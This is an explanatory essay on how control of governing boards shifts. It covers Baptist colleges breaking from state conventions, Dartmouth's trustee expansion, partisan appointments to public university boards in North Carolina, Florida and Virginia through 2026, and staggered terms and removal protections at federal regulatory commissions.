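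In February 2011 Baylor University's regents opened their board to Christians of other denominations, and in October the convention approved a new agreement that gave Baylor more influence over who sat on the board. Under Baylor's bylaws, the convention may still elect up to 25% of a group of regents, but Baylor decides how many. A five-person committee makes the first nominations, and three of its members are Baylor's president and chair, or their stand-ins, and a third person the chair picks. The regents can then reject any nominee whose service they judge not to be in Baylor's best interest. If they reject a second candidate for the same seat, they may fill it themselves.

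Baylor's graduates have fewer seats on the board than the convention does, but their seats are better protected. A 2016 legal settlement with the alumni association guarantees graduates at least three regents for twenty years, and the bylaws acknowledge that it limits the regents' freedom to change that number. But the bylaws describe the convention's right to elect regents as a delegation that Baylor can withdraw.

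### Wake Forest, Furman and the price of leaving

Wake Forest University in North Carolina had left first. Its trustees changed how they were selected in December 1985, and the following year the state convention agreed to let them elect the whole board in exchange for ending its funding of the university. This cost Wake Forest little. The year before, the convention had contributed $500,000 to a budget of $141 million, or about 0.35%, according to Baptist News Global.

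Less than a month after Baylor acted, the trustees of Furman University in South Carolina took sole power over their own elections on October 15, 1990, and unanimously elected five new members the next day, according to the university's chronology. Negotiators for Furman and the state Baptist convention later agreed on a covenant that reserved 60% of the seats for South Carolina Baptists. But in 1992 the convention's messengers voted to cut all legal and financial ties with Furman.

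By 1994, Stetson University in Florida, Samford University in Alabama and Mississippi College had also made their boards self-perpetuating, according to the moderate group Texas Baptists Committed (1994). Meredith College, a women's college in North Carolina, did the same a few years later. Its trustees said parts of the convention were growing hostile to women as leaders. Baptist Press reported that the convention then provided about 4% of Meredith's operating budget.

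With so little money at stake, a convention had little leverage in threatening to stop its payments. In 2007, the North Carolina convention's directors adopted a plan under which its five remaining colleges would elect their own trustees and lose the convention's direct funding over four years (Baptist News Global, *Plan allows N.C. colleges to elect trustees but give up funding*, 2007). A convention that wanted to keep a college against its trustees' wishes had to rely on the law.

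### Shorter College

Shorter College in Georgia had given up more control than Baylor. In 1959 it amended its charter to let the Georgia Baptist Convention name all its trustees, which under state law made the convention a member of the corporation. In 2001, after the college's accreditor had questioned whether the college was independent enough, the convention rejected the college's candidates for two board vacancies and named its own. The trustees then tried to amend the bylaws to gain some say in appointments. The convention refused and named several more trustees, whom the college would not seat.

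A majority of the old board then voted to dissolve the college. They planned to give its assets to a foundation whose directors the convention could not choose or remove. The foundation would take the name Shorter College and carry on teaching. The trustees chose this route because Georgia law let them dissolve the college without the convention's approval, which they would have needed to merge it or dispose of its assets.

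The trial court accepted the plan, but the Court of Appeals rejected it. On May 23, 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by four votes to three, according to The Pathway's *Georgia Supreme Court rules against renegade college trustees* (2005). The majority reasoned in *Shorter College v. Baptist Convention of Georgia* (FindLaw) that a corporation has dissolved only if it has wound up its affairs. The trustees could have closed Shorter and given all its assets to an existing university such as Emory or Mercer, but they could not close it on paper and reopen it with a different way of choosing the board.

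The majority accepted that the trustees had acted in good faith to protect the college's accreditation, but still ruled against them. The dissenting judges thought good faith should have settled the case. They argued that the trustees of a nonprofit owe their duty to its mission, not its members, and that losing accreditation would have devastated a college whose mission was to teach. The argument is serious, but under it almost any board could remove its appointer by deciding that the appointer was bad for the mission.

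The court declined to reconsider in July. The outgoing chairman, Gary Eubanks, conceded that trustees the convention had elected would soon have "complete, absolute control" (Pierce, 2005, *Shorter College to stay with Georgia convention after losing court appeal*).

### Five agencies in Missouri

Missouri offers the best comparison because five boards under one convention changed their charters at almost the same time and got different results. The Baptist Home, which runs retirement communities, changed its charter in September 2000. Missouri Baptist University, the Missouri Baptist Foundation, the Windermere conference centre and the newspaper Word&Way followed in 2001. *Appeals Court affirms lower-court ruling in Baptist Home and University cases* (2019), published in the convention's own journal, The Pathway, reports that contemporary estimates put their combined assets at more than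 $250 million and that the boards rejected binding arbitration. The convention sued all five in August 2002.

The convention appointed 27 of the university's trustees to three-year terms, with a limit of three terms in a row. If the terms were evenly staggered, nine seats came up each year, and a faction in control of the convention could have won a majority in two annual meetings by replacing every trustee whose term ended. If it renewed everyone who was eligible, only about three seats would have opened each year, and winning a majority would have taken five meetings.

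| Agency | Protection for the convention in the old charter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windermere | None: no members, no consent clause | Stayed independent; last case ended in 2014 |
| Word&Way | No ruling | Stayed independent; convention dropped its claims |
| Missouri Baptist Foundation | Consent clause | Returned to the convention after a final appeal in 2016 |
| Missouri Baptist University | Consent clause | Returned in 2019 |
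| The Baptist Home | Consent clause | Returned in 2019 |

A consent clause requires an outside body to approve any change to a charter. The university's trustees could amend its articles only "subject to the approval of the Missouri Baptist Convention", and the Baptist Home's 1960 articles had a similar condition. Both boards had asked for approval of earlier changes, but in 2000 and 2001 they amended their articles without asking, and the convention objected.

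Windermere's articles had no such clause, and the convention itself was responsible for the omission. It had run the centre directly until 2000, when it moved the property into a new corporation. Its executive director and a lawyer working for its executive board drafted the articles, which let the convention elect the trustees but also stated that the corporation would have no members. Messengers approved the text on October 31, 2000, after the meeting's daily bulletin had printed it in full. About a month before that vote, the Baptist Home's trustees had shown that a board could take over the election of its own members. Windermere's trustees removed the convention's right to elect them in July 2001.

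In *Executive Board of the Missouri Baptist Convention v. Carnahan* (2008), the Cole County Circuit Court explained that a parent body could protect its right to choose a board in two ways under Missouri law. The articles could establish members of the corporation, who would have to vote on any change to how trustees were chosen, or they could include a clause requiring the parent body's consent. The convention had used neither method, and the judge called its failure to use the first inexplicable. He thought Windermere's trustees had behaved with "a seemingly ungrateful spirit" but ruled in their favor, and the state's appeals court agreed in 2009. *Windermere lawsuit comes to an end* (Allen, 2014) reports that a second dispute, over the property, lasted until May 2014, when the convention lost because of procedural errors in its own appeal.

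The missing clause also affected who could sue. In Missouri, only the attorney general, a director or a member can ordinarily challenge a nonprofit's power to act, and the convention was none of these. In *Executive Board of the Missouri Baptist Convention v. Missouri Baptist University* (2019), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that a consent clause gave the convention an enforceable right of its own, and therefore standing to sue. The judges rejected the Baptist Home's argument that its clause had been void from the start because the law in 1960 did not mention such clauses. They read the old statute as setting minimum requirements that founders could add to, and doubted that legislators had meant to leave donors helpless against "rogue board members".

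The university also argued that the convention had behaved badly first. It said that a campaign called Project 1000 had recruited messengers to elect conservatives, and that the convention had changed its nominating rules to put conservatives on boards. The appeals judges were willing to decide whether a religious charity had followed its own articles, but they would not consider this defence because the university had tied it to disputes over creationism and Noah's ark, which they would not rule on. They also found the defence too badly drafted to answer. So, as in the Southern Baptist case of 1987, no court decided whether the appointments amounted to an unfair takeover.

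The university's trustees gave up in February 2019, and trustees elected by the convention met on campus that March, as The Pathway reported. By then the old board and its chosen successors had governed for about six three-year terms under an amendment that the courts found invalid. Even the slow version of the convention's takeover would have taken only five years. The courts eventually enforced the consent clause, but it did not stop the trustees from acting without consent and defending their action for seventeen years.

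### The national convention becomes sole member

The national convention tried to keep its own agencies from leaving. In 1997 its Executive Committee asked all twelve to name the convention as sole member of their corporations, which would give the convention a veto over charter changes. The Texas convention had lacked such a veto at Baylor.

Eleven complied, and New Orleans Seminary held out. Conservatives had controlled nearly every national board since 1989, so moderates were not behind the seminary's resistance. Its trustees argued that sole membership was a poor fit with Baptist church government and Louisiana law. Southern Baptist Texan's *NOBTS ‘sole membership’ charter OK’d* explains that they feared anyone who sued the seminary might also be able to collect from the convention. A parent body that takes full control of a charity may become liable for its debts.

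In April 2004 the trustees proposed to let messengers choose in 2005 between sole membership and another legal device, which the trustees had not yet worked out. Rather than wait, messengers voted that June by about two to one to "respectfully request" sole membership, according to Baptist News Global. The trustees agreed in October by 35 votes to 1, but recorded their reservations. In June 2005 messengers approved the new charter by 5,627 votes to 1,528.

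Sole membership protects the convention's right to choose trustees, whoever controls the convention. It would have stopped a moderate board from escaping conservative control in the 1980s, and it would stop today's boards from escaping control by Willy Rice's supporters if they keep winning the convention's presidency.

### Rescue or seizure

The trustees of Baylor and Windermere both used a legal power to amend their charters without outside consent. At Baylor, this protected a long-established university from a faction that had already taken control of the national seminaries. At Windermere, a board less than a year old used it to take a conference centre from the body that had just given it the land. Supporters of the Missouri trustees would object to that description, because those trustees were also trying to keep their institutions out of the conflict that had spread from the national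 convention. But sitting trustees can use this power whether or not their fears are justified.

Even at Baylor the fears are hard to assess. Texas conservatives did not win the state convention in the years that followed. In 1998 hundreds of conservative churches gave up on it and formed their own, according to Baptist News Global. On that evidence, the trustees took the power to elect the board away from voters who later rejected the outcome the trustees feared. The trustees' best answer is that nobody could have known this in 1990, and that if they had waited for a conservative majority on the board, it would have been too late to act.

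The convention later moved to the right. In 2016 it in effect expelled two churches that affirmed gay members, and in 2022, after Baylor recognised an LGBTQ student group, it opened talks on changing its agreement with the university. It had to negotiate because it no longer elected the whole board. If it had still done so, it could have started replacing regents at its next annual meeting.

Baylor's independence also means that nobody outside the university can easily correct the regents if they go wrong. The regents can amend the charter themselves, and they have used that power to approve cutting their board from 36 members to 16. They have also made one part of the old settlement hard for future majorities to change. At least two-thirds of the regents, not counting the alumni, faculty and student seats, must be Baptists. Changing that rule takes the votes of three-quarters of the Baptist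 regents, and the Texas convention has no vote on it.

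## University boards, 2004 to 2026

Baylor's trustees kept control of their board by ending an outside body's power to appoint members, and in 2007 the trustees of Dartmouth College, a private university in New Hampshire, did so by adding seats. Trustees of a state university can do neither, because politicians fill most of the seats and write the rules for filling them. In North Carolina, Florida and Virginia, control of university boards has followed control of the state government, sometimes after two years and sometimes within a day.

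The table counts from each group's first appointments to the date it held a majority.

| Board and new group | Seats | Terms | Who fills the seats | Time to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, petition candidates from 2004 | 18, later 26 | 4 years | The board itself, with alumni electing eight | Never (four seats in four years) |
| University of North Carolina, Republican legislature from 2011 | 32, later 24 | 4 years | The legislature | Two years at most |
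| New College of Florida, Governor DeSantis in 2023 | 13 | 5 years | Governor six, a state board five, faculty and students one each | Less than a month |
| University of Virginia, Governor Youngkin from 2022 | 17 | 4 years | Governor, if the legislature confirms | Two years |
| University of Virginia, Governor Spanberger in 2026 | 17 | 4 years | The same | One day |
| George Mason University, Governor Spanberger in 2026 | 16 | 4 years | The same | One day |

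### Dartmouth adds eight seats

Until September 2007, Dartmouth's board had 18 seats. Alumni elected eight trustees and the board appointed eight, according to The Dartmouth's *College board set apart from peers* (2010). The president of the college and the governor of New Hampshire held the other two seats. The Alumni Council proposed three candidates for each alumni vacancy. Anyone else could get on the ballot with 500 alumni signatures, under an earlier version of Dartmouth College's *Petition for Alumni Trustee Nomination* (2025).

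Critics of the college's leadership used the petition route to win four alumni seats in a row between 2004 and 2007. They were winning about one a year, which is how often an alumni seat would open if most trustees served two four-year terms. At that pace they could have held all eight alumni seats by about 2011. They would have been two short of a majority on the 18-member board, but would have had as many seats as the trustees the board had chosen for itself. The college president and the state governor would then have had the deciding votes.

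On September 8, 2007, Dartmouth's board voted to add eight seats and to fill all of them itself (Fain, 2007, *Dartmouth Expands Board, Reducing Role of Alumni Elections*). Alumni still elected eight trustees, but their share of the board fell from 44% to 31%. A majority now requires 14 trustees, six more than alumni can elect.

The chairman, Charles Haldeman, said that more elections would not be good for Dartmouth after such divisive ones. In a statement published in The New York Sun's *Dartmouth Guts Power of Competitively Elected Trustees*, the board argued that elections do not ensure that the college gets the talents it needs. It added that Dartmouth still had a higher proportion of alumni-nominated trustees than any peer. A board committee had also complained of "Washington-style electioneering", which it thought drove good candidates away.

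ACTA, a group that campaigns for trustees and alumni to be more active in universities, replied (2007) that alumni had rejected similar election changes a year earlier. It also said the college refused to reveal how many trustees had voted for the expansion. At a forum in Boston, one alumnus congratulated the trustees on a difficult job, and another told them they had "squashed the dissent of the alumni who've risen up".

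The board had a fair case for growing, since it was the second smallest in the Ivy League, but that case didn't require it to fill every new seat itself. Adding four seats for each side would have made the board just as large and kept the old balance. The committee also recommended giving each alumnus a single vote. Under that system, three official candidates would tend to split the vote against one petitioner, and the Alumni Council now proposes only one or two candidates.

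Petition candidates won a majority on the alumni association's executive committee in 2007, and the association sued Dartmouth College that autumn. The next year alumni elected opponents of the lawsuit to the committee, which dropped it. A second lawsuit, by individual alumni, also failed to restore the old balance between board and alumni nominees. The board filled five of the new seats in September 2008, and in 2009 it denied Todd Zywicki, one of the four petition trustees, a second term. Today the board nominates sixteen of Dartmouth's trustees and alumni nominate eight.

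Adding seats to a board usually helps a challenger who has won the power to fill them, such as a mayor who adds ten seats to a water board. At Dartmouth, however, the sitting majority had that power, and it added seats while it still had more votes than it needed.

### The University of North Carolina

The two chambers of North Carolina's legislature elect the Board of Governors, which oversees all the state's public universities. In 2010 the board had 32 voting members with four-year terms, half of which ended every two years. That November, Republicans won both chambers for the first time in more than a century. They elected 16 members in 2011 and the other 16 in 2013. If even one of the remaining members was on their side in 2011, they had a majority that year; otherwise, the staggered terms delayed it by two years.

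The change that drew most attention began in January 2015, when the board announced that Thomas Ross, a Democrat who had been president of the university system since 2011, would leave the following year. Its chairman praised Ross's work and denied that politics had influenced the decision. In February the board closed a poverty research centre at the Chapel Hill law school whose director had often criticised Republican leaders. It later hired Margaret Spellings, who had been education secretary under George W. Bush, to succeed Ross. As at the Southern Baptist seminaries, the new majority did not replace the president as soon as it had the votes.

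In 2017 the legislature cut the board from 32 members to 24, in two steps, by electing fewer people as terms ended. Supporters said a smaller board would work better. The cut did little to change who controlled the board, because the same two chambers still filled every seat and half the terms still ended every two years.

The legislature's changes to the campus boards mattered more. Most campuses had 13 trustees. The Board of Governors chose eight, the governor chose four, and the student body president held the last seat. In November 2016 voters elected a Democratic governor, Roy Cooper, and kept a Republican legislature. In December, before Cooper took office, the legislature passed House Bill 17, which gave it the governor's four appointments on each campus. After that it chose 12 of the 13 trustees, four directly and eight through the Board of Governors.

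The legislature had let a Republican governor fill the four seats, and took them away only after voters had chosen a Democrat. That timing is hard to explain as an effort to fix university governance. Republicans could point out that the state constitution leaves the selection of trustees to the legislature, and that the governor had only ever filled those seats under a statute. Four of 13 seats also could never have given Cooper control of a campus.

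### New College of Florida

Florida's constitution gives each state university 13 trustees. The governor appoints six and a statewide Board of Governors appoints five, all to staggered five-year terms. The other two are the head of the faculty senate and the student body president. The governor also appoints 14 of the 17 members of the Board of Governors, and so has indirect influence over the five trustees it appoints. By the formula, a governor who controlled appointments to all 11 of those seats, and had no allies among the sitting trustees, would need about 3.2 years to fill the seven that make a majority.

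In early January 2023, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who had just won a second term, named six new trustees to New College, a small liberal arts college in Sarasota. The Board of Governors appointed another, according to the AAUP, the professors' association that had investigated the Concordia dispute. In less than a month, new appointees held seven of the 13 seats. Staggered terms protect a board only if most seats are held by people with time left in their terms, and that January DeSantis could fill all six of the governor's seats.

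On January 31 the new board removed the college's president, Patricia Okker, and named Richard Corcoran, a former state education commissioner, interim president, according to the public radio station WUSF (2023). The trustees and administration then closed the office for outreach and inclusion and the gender studies programme. They also changed admission standards and started athletic programmes without meaningful faculty involvement, according to the AAUP, which voted to sanction the college. An AAUP sanction, which has no legal force, is a public finding that an institution has broken the association's standards for sharing decisions with faculty.

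The AAUP described the appointments as a "hostile takeover". The new trustees thought the faculty had captured the college first, and that an elected governor was taking it back. They made their aim public from the start, promising, as the AAUP quotes them, to show that public universities corrupted by "woke nihilism" could be "recaptured, restructured, and reformed".

### Virginia's four-year cycle

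The governor of Virginia appoints the boards of visitors that run the state's public universities. Under the Code of Virginia's *Members of governing boards*, members serve four-year terms, may serve two in a row, and need confirmation by the General Assembly, the state legislature. Someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the old term. Virginia's governors also serve four years and cannot serve two terms in a row, so a governor who replaces everyone whose term ends will have appointed entire boards by the time they leave office.

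At George Mason University, near Washington, about four of the 16 board members' terms end each summer. A new governor takes office in January, so the first round of appointments comes after six months and the third after two and a half years. The third round gives the governor a majority, raising the number of seats they have filled from eight to twelve. *University board fight ends; Spanberger to fill 22 seats* (Andrews, 2025) reports that Jim Finkelstein, a retired George Mason professor, gave three years as the normal wait for a majority.

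Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who took office in January 2022, kept close to that timetable. In June 2022 he named his first four members at George Mason. At the University of Virginia, his third round of appointments, in June 2024, brought his appointees to 13 of the 17 voting members, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *In brief*. A year later he had appointed every member, according to *With four new appointees, entire Board of Visitors now Youngkin-appointed* (2025) in The Cavalier Daily, the student newspaper.

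Because board terms were staggered, Youngkin was more than halfway through his own term before his appointees held a majority on the University of Virginia's board. His successor would normally have had to wait just as long. If nobody had left early, Youngkin's appointees would have kept their majority for four years, until the summer of 2028, with more than half of that time falling after he left office.

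The new majorities soon clashed with university presidents. Jim Ryan resigned as president of the University of Virginia in June 2025, during a Justice Department investigation of its diversity programmes. He later alleged that three board members, possibly working with Youngkin, may have been behind the pressure on him. Text messages that the university released after a public records request showed that board members often coordinated with Youngkin or his top aides (*Gov. Abigail Spanberger reshapes UVA Board of Visitors after turbulent year*, Virginia Magazine, 2026). The messages are good evidence that the governor influenced the board, but they do not establish who caused the resignation, because the federal government was also applying pressure.

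At George Mason, Youngkin's appointees and Trump administration officials tried to oust the president, Gregory Washington, who refused to go. At the Virginia Military Institute, a state military college, the board voted in February 2025 not to renew the contract of its superintendent, Cedric Wins.

### The Senate refuses to confirm

Democrats controlled the legislature during Youngkin's last two years as governor and began to reject his appointees. In a January 2025 statement from his office, *Governor Glenn Youngkin on the Senate's Rejection*, Youngkin said that Senate Democrats had rejected highly qualified people without giving a single substantive reason. The Democrats said they objected to the politicisation of the universities.

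On June 9, 2025, a Virginia Senate committee voted 8 to 4 against sending the full Senate a resolution confirming eight appointees at the three universities. Appointees in Virginia can serve before the legislature confirms them, so all eight were already on their boards. The state's Republican attorney general, Jason Miyares, advised the boards to keep them because the full General Assembly had not voted. Nine Democratic senators then sued the heads of the three boards.

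Virginia's constitution bars an appointee from staying in office once the General Assembly has refused to confirm them. In *L. Louise Lucas, et al. v. Charles Stimson, et al* (2025), Judge Jonathan Frieden of the Fairfax County Circuit Court decided on July 29 that one committee's vote could amount to that refusal, a question no Virginia court had been asked before. He reasoned that an appointee needs a majority in both chambers, so a refusal by the Senate alone is enough. The Senate's rules let a committee decide whether a resolution reaches the floor, so when the committee voted down the confirmation resolution, it did so on the Senate's behalf.

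Frieden defined a refusal as a deliberate act, and suggested that a committee that did nothing might not have refused anyone. He acknowledged that his reading let 8 of the state's 40 senators block an appointment, but noted that minorities of the Senate already decide much of its business. He also held that the harm lay in ignoring the senators' votes, whether the disputed members were making good decisions or bad ones. So, as in the Baptist lawsuits, the court ruled on the procedure and did not address the argument about capture.

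According to Kerley, Youngkin argued that one committee had no authority to do a job the constitution gives to the whole legislature. The state Supreme Court declined to review the injunction in November, and the trial court scheduled the case for dismissal in June 2026. Frieden's ruling was therefore preliminary, and no higher court decided the question.

The committee had met again in August. By then it had rejected 22 appointees: ten at George Mason, seven at the Virginia Military Institute and five at the University of Virginia, according to The Cavalier Daily (2025).

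### Boards with empty seats

The Senate could reject appointees but could not appoint their replacements. After the second round of rejections, George Mason's board had six of its 16 members left, and its bylaws required eight for a quorum, as Navarro (2025) explained in *How Board of Visitors Turbulence Impacts Mason*. The board lacked a quorum from September until January.

The six remaining members, all Youngkin appointees, kept working through the executive committee. The board's head, Charles Stimson, cited a bylaw that he said allowed the committee to meet. It had five members, and in October it met online and passed a motion, according to Virginia Business. Scott Surovell, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opposed the practice, and faculty critics called the committee "rogue". By removing ten other Youngkin appointees, the Senate had stopped the full board from acting, but for four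 months it had also left decisions to a committee on which three votes made a majority.

The University of Virginia's board still had 12 of its 17 members, all appointed by Youngkin. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, won the governor's race in November 2025 by 15 points and asked the board not to choose Ryan's replacement until she could fill the vacancies. The faculty senate and nine deans also wanted a pause. On December 19 the board signed a five-and-a-half-year contract with Scott Beardsley, the dean of the university's business school. Rachel Sheridan, who headed the board, told a Senate subcommittee that the university needed stable leadership.

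The contract would outlast the majority that signed it. It gave Beardsley $1.3 million a year in base pay. A new majority could still replace him as president, but Virginia Magazine estimated that dismissing him over a flawed search could cost more than $3 million.

### Twenty-seven appointments in a day

Spanberger took office on January 17, 2026, and named 27 university board members that day: twelve at George Mason, ten at the University of Virginia and five at the Virginia Military Institute (Andrews 2026, *Spanberger appoints 27 university board members, including Northam*). Finkelstein had predicted in December that it would be unprecedented in modern Virginia for a governor to appoint a majority of George Mason's board within a month of taking office.

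Most of these seats were open because the Senate had refused the previous governor's appointees, which left the seats for Spanberger to fill. The rest came from resignations. Five members of the University of Virginia's board, including Sheridan, resigned the day before the inauguration, reportedly at Spanberger's urging, and Stimson left George Mason's board the same day. The five resignations gave Spanberger ten of the 17 seats at the University of Virginia. Without them, she would have started with five and waited for at least one annual round of appointments to win a majority.

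Board terms at both universities were as staggered in 2026 as in 2022. The staggering had delayed Youngkin because the members he inherited kept their seats, but the seats Spanberger needed were already empty when she took office, so she did not have to wait.

Her appointments were less partisan than their speed suggests. She appointed Tom Davis, a former Republican congressman, at George Mason. One of her appointees at the University of Virginia had donated only to Republican candidates, including Youngkin, though five others had each given tens of thousands of dollars to Virginia Democrats. In June she gave Amanda Pillion, a Youngkin appointee, a second term.

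### Removal at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech had no such run of vacancies. In the spring of 2026, nearly all of its 13 board members were Youngkin appointees, and the university was about to choose a new president. Spanberger named four new members and then dismissed the board's head, John Rocovich, whose term ran until June 2027. Cardinal News reported that her letter accused him of breaking the board's code of ethics and other rules but gave no details.

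Virginia's statute allows the governor to remove a board member for cause, defined as malfeasance, misfeasance, incompetence or gross neglect of duty, and requires a written public statement of the reasons. But the governor is the sole judge of whether the cause is sufficient. That comes close to removal at will, if the governor is willing to make the accusation in writing and take the criticism for it.

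Criticism had usually deterred governors from removing board members. Rocovich said that no governor had dismissed a Virginia Tech board member for cause in the university's 154 years. Youngkin had removed a member of the University of Virginia's board in 2025, but that member was his own appointee. Earlier governors had threatened removals but held back. Fixed terms in Virginia had depended partly on this restraint, as federal commissioners' terms long did.

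Rocovich denied any wrongdoing. He pointed out that he had put Spanberger's appointees on the search committee for the next president before their terms began, and that she had campaigned against this kind of interference. Surovell praised Spanberger for dealing with "the Youngkin Board of Visitors hangover". Rocovich sued, and a Richmond judge heard arguments in November (Paullin, 2026, *Richmond judge hears arguments in suit brought against governor*).

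Removing him replaced the board's head in the middle of a presidential search but did not give Spanberger a majority. She expected to have at least five appointees on the board by July, and she would need seven.

### Who a public university answers to

Politicians of both parties have defended their appointments by arguing that a public university spends public money under powers the state gave it, so someone voters can dismiss should have the last word on who runs it. On this view, if professors and administrators could keep a board beyond elected officials' control, the public would have no lawful way to change a university that had gone wrong. Virginia's statutes provide that the boards "shall at all times be under the control of the General Assembly".

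The opposing argument is that a university's work depends on judgements about teaching and research that should not change with each election. Trustees can be bound to put the institution first even when a governor appointed them. The AAUP accused New College's new trustees of neglecting their duty to the college in order to pursue the governor's political goals.

Most people on both sides accept some political control, and they mostly disagree about how quickly an election should take effect. Staggered terms are a compromise that lets voters change a board only if they keep wanting the change for two or three years. On that view, DeSantis and Spanberger both got control faster than staggered terms were meant to allow, while the Republican legislature in North Carolina got its majority at about the intended speed. Spanberger has a better excuse than DeSantis because she inherited boards that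 could barely function, including one that could not lawfully meet as a full board. That excuse covers the vacancies at George Mason, but it is weaker for the five resignations at the University of Virginia and weakest for the dismissal at Virginia Tech.

Virginia's legislature tried to slow the cycle. In 2026 both chambers passed a bill to replace the two possible four-year terms with a single six-year term, followed by a gap of at least two years. The bill also required the legislature to confirm appointees before they took office, according to The News-Gazette. Creigh Deeds, the Democratic senator who led the effort, wanted to insulate the universities from partisan politics.

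Spanberger vetoed the bill in May. According to Virginia Magazine's *BOV bill hits wall* (2026), she argued that longer terms would not make the boards more stable and that a group of appointees intent on disruption would be disruptive regardless of their terms. In her written explanation, she said parts of the bill could undermine the efforts of "my Administration and Boards" to stabilise the universities, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Wave of vetoes from Gov. Spanberger tables Democratic priorities*.

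Each of them is partly right. On a board of 17, six-year terms would have raised the wait for a majority from about 2.1 years to 3.2 by the formula, and a governor would have filled about 11 seats through expiring terms in four years instead of all 17. But the governor would still have gained a majority before leaving, with less than a year left to use it, and those appointees would then have outnumbered the next governor's for most of the following term. The bill also would not have stopped members from resigning when a new governor asked them to.

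## Regulatory commissions: staggered terms and the power to dismiss, 1935 to 2026

Virginia's governors could legally dismiss university board members but seldom did. From 1935 until June 2026, by contrast, the law barred American presidents from dismissing most members of federal regulatory commissions over policy disagreements. Presidents often resented these commissioners but had to wait for seats to open. Because this happened at a dozen commissions under successive presidents, scholars have been able to measure how long the wait lasts.

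### The standard design

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and Congress later copied its design for dozens of other bodies. The president nominates five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them to staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1914 statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause removal. Today the president also chooses which commissioner is chair, and a new president can change the chair on the first day in office.

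Franklin Roosevelt tested the removal rule soon after taking office in 1933. William Humphrey, a Republican FTC commissioner, opposed the New Deal, and Roosevelt dismissed him without accusing him of neglect or misconduct. Humphrey sued for back pay but died during the case, so his estate continued it. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work was more like that of a legislature and a court than that of an executive department, and that Congress could therefore limit the president's power to dismiss its members.

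Within weeks of the ruling, the House relied on it to add the same protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted this in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Lawmakers usually said they wanted experts to run these bodies, but Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, put more weight on distrust of the sitting president. In 1971 Richard Nixon proposed a consumer safety agency inside a cabinet department. Democrats in Congress worried about his ties to business and instead created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, with staggered seven-year terms. A president may accept such a design because whoever is in office when a commission opens appoints all its first members, and staggered terms keep some of them in place under the next president.

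### How long presidents waited

Devins and Lewis initially suspected that the protections hardly mattered, because commissioners left so often that a new president could quickly replace most of them. They tested this with membership records from twelve commissions under presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush, measuring how long each president took to gain control during a first term. They had 90 cases, each pairing one president with one commission.

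They measured control in two ways. A president has a party majority when most members belong to the president's party, whoever appointed them, and an absolute majority when the president has appointed most of the members.

| What the president gained | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Party majority, all presidents | 9 to 10 months |
| Party majority, after a president of the same party | 1 to 2 months |
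| Party majority, after a president of the other party | 13 to 14 months |
| Party majority, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush | 20 months |
| Absolute majority, all presidents | 26 months |

The hunch was wrong. The waits were substantial, and recent presidents had waited longer than most of their predecessors. Still, leaving out the evenly divided Federal Election Commission, every president eventually got a party majority on every commission, except Jimmy Carter at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

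The absolute majorities came sooner than the terms alone would allow. By the time-to-majority formula, a president who starts with no appointees on a five-member commission with seven-year terms needs 4.2 years to appoint three members, which is longer than a presidential term. Much of the difference is due to commissioners who left early.

Party majorities came even sooner, partly because of the party cap. If the old president's party holds three of the five seats, the new president's party usually has the other two, so it needs only one more. The formula gives about 17 months for one seat with seven-year terms and 12 months with five-year terms. The average after a change of party was between those figures, at 13 to 14 months. By keeping the losing party on the commission, the cap also gives that party a head start when it next wins the presidency.

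Outgoing presidents and sitting commissioners tried to lengthen the wait. Presidents usually gave the longest-lasting terms to members of their own party. When the other party won the White House, the first seats to open therefore tended to be ones it already held, and filling them added nothing to its total. Commissioners from the opposition party also stayed longer after a change of party in the White House, leaving about four and a half months before their terms ended, on average, compared with eleven months for members of the new president's party. Some stayed on after their terms expired, until the Senate confirmed a successor.

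From the mid-1970s, the Senate also took longer to confirm nominees, especially for seats reserved for the opposition party. Opposition senators used holds, which delay a vote on a nominee, to make the president accept their own choices for those seats. They often agreed to confirm the president's candidate only as part of a package with theirs. Daniel Ho, a legal scholar whose work Devins and Lewis cite, found that the share of nominees confirmed within two days of each other rose from 24% before 1980 to 48% afterwards.

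### Whether party caps produce real opponents

A president could get around a party cap by appointing people who belonged to the other party in name only. A Democratic president, for example, might fill a Republican seat with a Republican who agreed with Democrats on everything the commission decided. If presidents did this regularly, the cap would no longer limit their control of the commission.

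Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018). They studied nearly 600 appointees to more than 20 agencies under six presidents, and estimated how liberal or conservative each one was from their campaign donations, whatever their official party. Appointees from the other party were real opponents of the president who nominated them, and the ideological distance grew as conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans became rare. Donations are an imperfect measure, since they can't be used to place people who give no money, and a donor's general politics may not predict a vote on radio licences. But Ho similarly concluded that appointees from the other party were particularly loyal to their own party.

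Devins and Lewis argue that this loyalty changed what a president gained by waiting. Before about 1980, when the parties overlapped ideologically, a Republican majority on a commission might still disagree with a Republican president. Once the parties had separated, a president waited longer for a majority but could rely on it more. The evidence for the longer wait is stronger than the evidence for the greater reliability, because Devins and Lewis measured the timing of appointments directly but inferred much of the commissioners' loyalty from the growing division in Congress and from how presidents chose their nominees.

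### Commissioners from the industry

A party cap does not restrict where commissioners have worked. A company cannot appoint the commissioners who regulate it, but it can lobby the president to choose someone from its industry. Humphrey himself was an example. Few people would have called him an independent expert, even though his case became the leading precedent for protecting independent expert commissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, drew on a history of the FTC to describe how Humphrey got his seat in 1925. Humphrey was a loyal Republican and former congressman with close ties to lumber companies in the Northwest, which had recently suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

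William Gormley measured the effect of such ties in *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (1979). The Federal Communications Commission regulates broadcasting, and several of its members had worked for broadcasters. Gormley compared their votes in the mid-1970s with the other commissioners' votes. The former broadcasters were more likely to side with the industry, but a commissioner's party predicted their votes better than a background in broadcasting did.

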